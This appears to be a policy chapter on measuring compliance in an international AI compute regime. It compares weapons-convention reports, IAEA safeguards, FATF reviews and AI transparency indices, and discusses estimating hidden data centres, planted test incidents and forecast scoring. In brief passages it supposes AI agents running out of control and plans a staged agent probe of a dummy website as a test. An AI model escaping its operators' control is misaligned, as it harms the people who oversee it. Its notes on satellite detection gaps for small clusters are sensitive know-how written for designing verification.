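Governments seldom read one another's reports either. Feakes described a poll of about 60 officials who handle the reports, taken at a workshop in Geneva. Of these, 29 percent never looked at other countries' reports, 30 percent hardly ever did, 34 percent sometimes did and only 7 percent did so regularly. Officials who attend a workshop on the subject are probably more interested than most, so the share of all such officials who read the reports may be even lower.

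Sending a report is also weak evidence of honesty. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, 1987, while running its secret biological weapons programme. A cheating government may have more reason to report than an honest one, because it wants to look innocent. In an invented example, 10 percent of members are cheating, and 70 percent of the cheats send a report but only 60 percent of honest members do. Receiving a member's report then raises the chance that the member is cheating from 10 percent to about 11.5 percent.

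Feakes reminded the meeting that the reports were not designed to assess compliance and are no substitute for verification. A government that leaves out a laboratory faces no penalty. Members still disagree about whether they are obliged to report at all, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

Many governments fail to report for practical reasons. The official in charge may have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, or may lack the time or technical knowledge. Bhutan argued at the same meeting that a lack of resources was the main obstacle, more than a lack of political will. Longer forms would reveal more but might lead some governments to stop submitting them. Preparing a report also makes ministries that rarely talk to each other find out what their country's laboratories are doing, a benefit that counting reports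 would not measure.

The convention's members would need consensus to improve the forms, which have changed little since 1991. Russia wants the forms to cover governments' military medical work abroad. The members' annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes. Talks on the forms continued in August 2026, ahead of a review conference due in 2027.

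### Declared and undeclared nuclear material

Each year, the IAEA's own staff decide what they can conclude about every state with a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's more limited conclusion is that a state's declared nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors check the material in declared plants against the state's accounts. The agency found no diversion of declared material in Iraq in the 1980s, but Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme. The "broader conclusion" is that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities, which also requires that staff find no sign of undeclared material or work. The agency considers this conclusion only for states with an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.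 It introduced the protocol in 1997 after failing to detect Iraq's secret programme.

The IAEA reached these results for 2024:

| Conclusion | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material in peaceful activities, with the search for undeclared material unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material in peaceful activities, in states without an additional protocol | 31 |
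| Particular items or facilities in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| Material at selected facilities in peaceful use or properly withdrawn from safeguards (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) | 5 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

Fewer than two in five of these 190 states received the broader conclusion. The 15 states without any conclusion had little or no nuclear material and still used a simplified agreement from 1974, which the agency now considers too weak to support one. Withholding a conclusion is sensible, because a regime that passed such states by default would group countries it hadn't checked with those it had.

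Iran's result for 2024 shows how little the limited conclusion can mean. Forty-five states had a full safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force. A table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency divides them into 31 whose declared material stayed in peaceful use and 14 with the outdated simplified agreement. Iran had far too much material for the simplified agreement, so it must have been one of the 31. A few months later the IAEA confirmed Iran's old secret programme, though it found no credible sign of a current one, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. These findings are consistent because a state can account for all the material it has declared and still have lied about something else.

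For 2025, 75 states again received the broader conclusion, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency could not reach a conclusion about the material at several Iranian facilities. It also withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its material. The agency found nothing suspicious there, so treating the conclusions as grades would penalise Ukraine for the effects of the invasion.

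A state with the broader conclusion can qualify for lighter routine inspections, and 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion had them for 2024. The conclusion also brings prestige. In November 2026, the United Arab Emirates advertised its fourth in a row, as Rasheed reported in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (2026). A state that fails faces no automatic penalty, though the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

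It is hard to tell whether the conclusions make states behave better. States choose whether to accept an additional protocol, and those with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse. A finding that states with the broader conclusion had fewer secret programmes would therefore mostly reflect which states chose to accept a protocol.

### AI companies' reports and scores

AI already has two reporting systems, though they cover companies and not states. In October 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for companies to explain how they follow the code. Its topics include risk assessment, security and incident handling.

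The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify or score them. Its first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Participation is therefore fairly good among the leading American companies, although a company that stays out loses only a little goodwill. The answers have the same defect as the biological weapons reports, because a careless company can write a reassuring answer as easily as a careful one can.

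The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their most important models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025, when the index covered 13 companies. Of those 13, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. Computing power is also what states in an AI regime would most want to know about.

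The index probably increased disclosure somewhat at first. For the 2024 edition, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each. The later fall in scores is harder to interpret because the researchers made many indicators more demanding and changed which companies they scored. The index cannot show which company is safest, since IBM leads it by a wide margin but few people worry about IBM building the most dangerous model.

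| System | What earns a good result | Who judges | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF reviews | Having the right laws and, separately, achieving results | Officials from other governments | Possible public listing, and caution from banks |
| Biological weapons reports | Sending the forms | Nobody | Nothing |
| Nuclear safeguards | Material accounted for and no sign of a secret programme | The IAEA's staff | Further demands and possible referral to the Security Council |
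| Hiroshima reports | Answering the questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing |
| Transparency index | Disclosing information about models | Academic researchers | Bad publicity |

### How scores go wrong

Reviewers can check a law from their desks, so states tend to earn marks more quickly for passing laws than for getting results. In March 2024 the FATF raised the United States' mark on company ownership from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant", mainly because a new law required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies registered to do business in the country. If an AI regime gave marks for passing a chip registration law, its scores could be just as misleading.

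Reviewers may also go easy on their friends. Officials who review another government know that their own will have its turn, and the reviewed country's allies help decide the final report. Nobody can say how much this inflates the FATF's marks, because there are no correct marks to compare them with. There is some evidence from the UN's human rights reviews, where Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found in 2022 that governments tended to raise the most sensitive abuses with rivals and safer subjects with friends.

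Professional staff are better scorers than peers, but governments can pressure them too. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to do business. In 2021, an outside investigation found that staff had altered the data for the 2018 edition so that China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th, at a time when the bank's leaders were seeking China's support for a capital increase. The bank abolished the ranking after the investigation. An AI regime would depend on China and the United States even more than the World Bank did.

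Scores also hurt weak states much more than strong ones. None of the 22 countries and territories on the June 2026 grey list had its own seat in the FATF. Members can be listed, as South Africa and Turkey have been, but no G7 country has ever been on the list, and neither has China. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put it on neither list. Banks can stop dealing with South Sudan at almost no cost, which isn't possible with the United States. The nuclear system is unequal in a different way. The five recognised nuclear powers have thousands of nuclear weapons between them, but they are judged only on selected facilities, of which there were ten in 2024 by JAEA's count.

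In 2024 the FATF tried to correct some of this by changing its rules to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. That should make the list fairer to poor countries, but it doesn't make the strongest countries easier to punish.

Counting every state equally would make this bias worse in AI. If 188 of 190 members declared all their chips and the United States and China declared none, the regime could report 99 percent compliance, even though the declarations would cover less than a fifth of the world's recent AI computing power.

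Governments also learn to aim at the score. In the FATF's previous round of reviews, 20 poor marks out of 40 for technical compliance were enough to send a country towards the grey list. A government with 21 could get below that threshold by fixing the two easiest deficiencies, even if they had little to do with how criminals moved money there. The biological weapons convention encourages new participants to begin with whatever forms they can complete. A country might send only a summary of its laws in the first year, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023) explains. This helps small health ministries, but the summary counts as one report, just as a full account of a biodefence programme would.

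Some efforts to satisfy reviewers do harm. The FATF asks governments to stop terrorists from using charities to move money, and some governments have used this as an excuse to restrict charities that criticise them. The FATF began to study such abuses in 2021 and has since revised its standard on charities to discourage them. An authoritarian government could misuse an AI regime in the same way, for example by jailing a researcher who spoke to foreign colleagues and saying the arrest helps protect model weights.

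## What an AI regime could measure

The number of violations a regime detects doesn't show how many occurred, because undetected violations leave no record. If a yearly report lists two violations among 190 members, inspectors may have caught the only two members that cheated, or two of forty. The count can also mislead about progress, since a regime that doubled its inspectors might find more violations and seem to be failing.

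Researchers who count drug users and trafficking victims have a similar problem, and some of their methods would work for counting hidden chips, though none solves the problem completely.

### Checking reports against another list

The simplest method is to compare what somebody reports with a list that somebody else has compiled. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did this by taking AI incidents from three public databases and matching them by type of risk to the filings that the companies involved made to the American securities regulator. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, so a regulator that relied on them would have heard of fewer than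 40.

The filings covered the relevant risk in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as a change to Google's search results that cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites. American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so many of these omissions were probably legal. Governments would also tend to report only what the form requires. A regime should therefore calculate completeness separately for each kind of incident, because an average could hide that one kind is almost entirely unreported.

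The independent list will have gaps too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A member could report every incident on such a list and still hide others.

Chip sales make a better list, because few factories can produce the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its data with public estimates of chip production and found that the data covered about 10 percent on average. Epoch AI used a similar comparison to get its figure of 46 percent for its map of data centres. The two projects count different things, so the difference doesn't show that the industry has become more open.

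Subtracting the chips that can be traced from the total also gives a rough limit on how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start with 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. The limit is still high, because a million chips like the H100 would fill more than 60,000 clusters of the size that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

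### Estimating what nobody has found

Two incomplete lists can show roughly how much both have missed. Suppose satellite images reveal 40 data centres in a country, power records reveal 30, and 24 appear in both. The images therefore caught 24 of the 30 sites in the power records, or 80 percent. If they caught the same share of all sites, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general, with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> sites on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

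*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different sites, so about four remain unknown. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea behind this method to an estimate of London's population in 1661. Biologists later used it to count fish. The method works with two lists if they are independent, meaning that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the second.

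Intelligence sources often fail this condition. Suppose the country really has 70 data centres, and that analysts working from images alone find 28 of them, including 12 that are also in the power records. The formula gives the right answer. Then the power company passes its list to the analysts, who photograph 12 more of the sites on it:

| | Before the tips | After the tips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in images | 28 | 40 |
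| Sites in power records | 30 | 30 |
| Sites in both | 12 | 24 |
| Known sites | 46 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 70 | 50 |

The analysts' estimate of the number of sites still hidden has fallen from 24 to four, even though they haven't discovered any that were missing from both lists. Epoch AI's searches are linked in this way. Its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from a newspaper, and they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A list of sites from news reports and a list from satellite images would therefore overlap too much.

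Estimates are also too low when some sites are harder to find by every method. If 20 of the 70 data centres were underground and had their own generators, both lists would miss them, and the formula would count only the other 50. Binette and Steorts prove that with two otherwise independent lists, this unevenness can never make the estimate too high in a large population. In one of their examples, the lists together contain a fifth of all cases, and the estimate is only five ninths of the true number. The estimate can be too high when a site that escapes one method is easier to find by another. A data centre with its own gas turbines might be missing from the power records but unusually easy to spot in a photograph.

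Governments have used such estimates for serious problems, including modern slavery. Britain estimated that it had 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013, using lists from six organisations that together named only 2,744 people. Silverman, who had made the estimate, found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible statistical models gave rather different answers.

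Estimates of the number of drug users in England varied much more. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used lists of people in treatment, arrested for possession, or on probation, which contained 192,551 users of heroin or crack cocaine. Four models that fitted the data perfectly put the total number of users at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the last, which experts considered infeasible. The police and the probation service had been referring people to treatment, so some of the overlap between lists reflected referrals rather than the number of users. Jones and colleagues recommend choosing sources that don't refer cases to each other. Where that is impossible, they suggest recording who referred each case and when.

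A central body could follow the second piece of advice by asking every supplier what first drew its attention to a site. Originator control might prevent a supplier from answering fully, but "another government's tip" would often be enough for the body to remove the site from the overlap.

An AI regime could also test the method on a total it already knew. Binette and Steorts did this by estimating the length of one organisation's list of victims from the names that also appeared elsewhere. In ten such tests, excluding an eleventh with no overlapping names, the typical estimate was 14 to 39 percent too low, depending on the model. For AI, analysts could estimate the number of declared data centres from images and power records, without looking at the declarations, and compare the result with the register. Hidden sites would be harder to find than declared ones, so passing this test would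 be encouraging but not conclusive. With only two sources, a cautious body would publish the result as "probably at least 50".

### Planting test cases

A regime can also create some events itself, so that it knows how many there were. If the central body arranges 20 harmless incidents in which an AI agent does something that members should report, and members report 14, the reporting rate is 70 percent. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 48 to 86 percent. With 200 tests and the same rate, it would narrow to between 63 and 76 percent.

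The rate can be used to estimate the number of real incidents. If members sent seven genuine alerts in the same year, the true number of incidents was perhaps 7 / 0.7 = 10, or between 8 and 15 if the interval is right. This assumes that members report real incidents as reliably as tests. They probably won't when an incident is embarrassing, whereas they have no reason to hide a test. So the 70 percent is best understood as an upper limit on the share of real incidents that members report.

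In a realistic test, a company's chief executive might agree to let an agent probe a dummy foreign website at some point during the year, without telling the staff who monitor the agents. Timing would start with the agent's first visit. The body would learn how long the company took to notice, how long it took to tell its government, and how long the government took to pass the warning on. A few officials in each capital would need a code identifying the incident as a test, in case somebody mistook it for an attack.

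The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a milder version of this test, with exercises at three levels. The simplest checks whether national contact points answer an emergency message at any hour, and how quickly. In another exercise, governments received details of an imaginary accident and practised reporting it through the real emergency channels. The largest exercises simulate a whole disaster. In June 2025, more than 75 countries spent 36 hours responding to an invented release of radioactive material from a Romanian power plant (IAEA, 2025). These exercises test whether a government can send and answer messages, but not whether it would admit to a real accident.

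A regime would also need to test how well inspectors can find hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, so a single detection rate would have depended mostly on how many small sites the sample contained. A regime could also pay a volunteer country to host a few undeclared clusters of different sizes, and record which ones other members reported. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI, though Baker and colleagues recommend that teams of experts try to defeat new monitoring devices before states rely on them.

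### Scoring forecasts

Analysts at the central body would often have to say how likely something is, and a regime could check their judgement over many cases. The usual measure is the Brier score. If an analyst gives an event a probability *f*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

The best Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. An analyst who says 75 percent gets 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses that scale, on which a 75 percent forecast scores 0.125 if the event happens. A regime would therefore have to specify which scale it used.

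The score rewards honesty. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 67 percent chance of an undeclared cluster. If she reports 67 percent, her expected score is 0.22. If she reports 100 percent to get an inspection approved, her expected score worsens to 0.33.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) applied this measure to 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged what had happened.

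The average score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who gave the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. Their main fault was too much caution. When they called an event likely, it happened more often than their percentages implied. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent, cut the typical gap between forecast and actual frequency from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

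These results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to judge clearly. When Mandel and Barnes included them with rough outcomes, the average rose to 0.090, which is still good. A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored another set of 2,013 forecasts and again found them accurate but too cautious. Yet most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

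Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the first study showed as much skill as it seemed to. More than half of the forecasts had nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many questions were easy, and 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. Experts had also rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when hindsight could influence them. The Brier score also penalizes a missed disaster and a false alarm equally, so an analyst whose only mistake was to miss a world war would still score very well.

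That last weakness would be serious for an AI regime, which looks for rare events. If 2 percent of suspected buildings hide a data centre, an analyst who gives every building a zero chance will score 0.02, far better than the Canadians, without finding any of them. The body should therefore compare each analyst's score with the score from giving every building a 2 percent chance, and list missed violations separately.

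Forecasts can be scored only when somebody learns the outcome. If inspectors visit only the most suspicious buildings, nobody finds out whether analysts were right to dismiss the others. Members could agree to let inspectors visit some buildings chosen at random. If inspectors visited 60 and found no violations, the body could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such buildings had one, assuming the inspectors missed nothing. Lowering that limit to 2 percent would take about 150 visits. Forecasts of things that will later be visible in images, such as whether a new hall will have cooling equipment by June, would be easier to score.

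### Indicators for each actor

The regime could use these methods to judge members, the intelligence services that supply reports, and the central body itself. Some of the following indicators have a precedent, while the ones marked "new" seem to have none:

| Actor | Indicator | How to calculate it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Completeness of declarations | Chips declared, divided by the estimated total in the country | By researchers, for their own maps |
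| | Delay of declarations | Days from installing chips to declaring them | By researchers, for company announcements |
| | Completeness of alerts | Share of known incidents, including tests, that the member reported | For companies' filings |
| | Delay of alerts | Hours from the start of an incident to the alert | Partly, in nuclear drills |
| | Corrections | Share of known errors that the member corrected before anyone asked | New |
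| Suppliers | Reliability | Shares of reports confirmed, false and unresolved | Roughly, for tips about Iraq |
| | Forecast score | Average Brier score | For Canadian analysts |
| Central body | Time to decision | Median days from receiving a report to a finding, counting open cases | Common in courts |
| | Leaks | Known leaks, plus marked test files that turn up elsewhere | New for such a body |
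| | Equal treatment | Share of equally strong cases that lead to an inspection, for strong and weak members | New |

A regime should measure reporting delays from the date of the event, because companies can take months to notice an incident. Satellite images give an independent date for construction, as the Federation of American Scientists showed when it compared pictures of the Ajman site with the builder's announcements.

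An AI regime could measure the share of corrections to a member's register that the member volunteers. This avoids punishing members for looking for mistakes. Corrections show care as well as error, and a member that never corrects its register may have made no mistakes or may never have looked for them.

For suppliers, the unresolved reports matter most. Suppose a service submits 40 reports, of which inspectors confirm 12, find four false and leave 24 unsettled. The service can claim that 75 percent of its settled reports were right, but the body has confirmed only 30 percent of all 40. A service could also improve its record by sending only reports it was nearly certain of. The body would then miss weak tips like the electrician's, which was worth investigating even though it had a 17 percent chance of being right. It would be better to have the service attach a probability to each report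 and to score the accuracy of those probabilities, so that the service could send a tip it honestly rated at 17 percent without hurting its reputation.

The central body could also make its performance look better than it is. If it settled five easy cases in 20 days each and left five hard ones open for a year, the median for settled cases would still be 20 days, so the measure must include open cases. Leaks are harder to measure because a competent spy leaves no trace. The body could store a few invented files, each naming a different harmless building, and watch whether the government concerned suddenly starts guarding or clearing one. That would be strong evidence of a leak, but seeing no reaction would be only weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

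To check whether it treats members equally, the body would compare cases in which its analysts had recorded similar probabilities. If 15 of 20 such cases against weak members led to an inspection, but only 6 of 20 against strong members did, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The body would have to count vetoed inspections as cases that did not lead to an inspection. A regime might need many years to collect 40 comparable cases.

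### Two states and their scores

Combining the indicators into one score requires decisions that have little to do with statistics. The table compares two invented states: Arvia, which declares nearly everything but slowly, and Belmark, which declares promptly but selectively. Each percentage is worth the same number of points, and each day or hour of delay subtracts one point from 100.

| Indicator | Arvia | Points | Belmark | Points |
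|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips declared | 95% | 95 | 60% | 60 |
| Test incidents reported | 18 of 20 | 90 | 11 of 20 | 55 |
| Corrections volunteered | 17 of 20 | 85 | 4 of 20 | 20 |
| Delay in declaring new chips | 70 days | 30 | 5 days | 95 |
| Delay in sending alerts | 50 hours | 50 | 15 hours | 85 |

If all five indicators count equally, Arvia wins by 70 points to 63. But three of them measure openness and only two measure speed. Arvia averages 90 for openness and 40 for speed, while Belmark averages 45 and 90. If openness and speed count equally instead, which could also fairly be called equal weighting, Belmark wins by 67.5 to 65.

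Larger changes in the weights have larger effects:

| Weight of openness | Weight of speed | Arvia | Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 60 | 72 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 67.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 75 | 58.5 |

The ranking changes when openness has about 53 percent of the weight. A government might reasonably give more weight to speed if it worries about runaway agents, or to openness if it worries about secret training runs. A 70-day delay is long enough to finish a training run, so even Arvia's honest disclosures would come too late for some purposes.

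Belmark's figure of 60 percent is the least certain number in the table. Suppose it declared 30,000 chips and analysts estimated that it had 50,000. If linked sources had made that estimate too low and the true number was 70,000, Belmark would have declared only 43 percent of its chips. The state that hides its chips best would gain most from this error. A regime would do better to publish the five figures with their ranges but without a total, and let each government choose its own weights.

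### What to publish, and who should calculate it

Most figures about members could be public. Publishing the number of test incidents a state reported, its delays in sending alerts and the corrections it volunteered would reveal nothing about spies. The share of its chips that a state declared is also safe to publish if the estimated total comes from sales records and commercial satellite images. If the estimate depends on an informant, the central body should publish a wide range or leave that evidence out of the public figure. The body's decision times and its record on equal treatment could be public too, once there are enough cases that nobody can recognise a particular one.

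Figures about suppliers need more care. Suppose two services send all the reports about one region, and the body announces that nine of their 12 reports were right. Each service can subtract its own results to learn how many reports the other sent and how many were right. To prevent this, the body could withhold such totals unless at least five services had contributed, preferably over several years, and give each service its own results privately. It should also keep detection rates for small clusters secret, because a cheat could use them to decide how large a cluster to build.

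Canada offers a useful precedent. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), the public entry for the data behind Mandel and Barnes's first study, lists each forecast's probability, outcome, difficulty and score among the dataset's contents, but not the forecasts' wording. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations without reading what the analysts wrote about particular countries.

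A small statistical office could calculate the scores, under the independent reviewers who can already read the secret files. Neither the members nor the central body should calculate their own, since each would be tempted to adjust them, as the World Bank's staff did with their ranking. The office would set its formulas before seeing each year's data and explain any later change. Two people could judge a sample of outcomes separately, as the Canadian study's experts did for 50 forecasts, agreeing on 90 percent. University researchers could repeat the public parts of the work using chip sales and satellite images. The office's budget should be fixed for several years, so that neither the United States nor China could cut it after a bad result.
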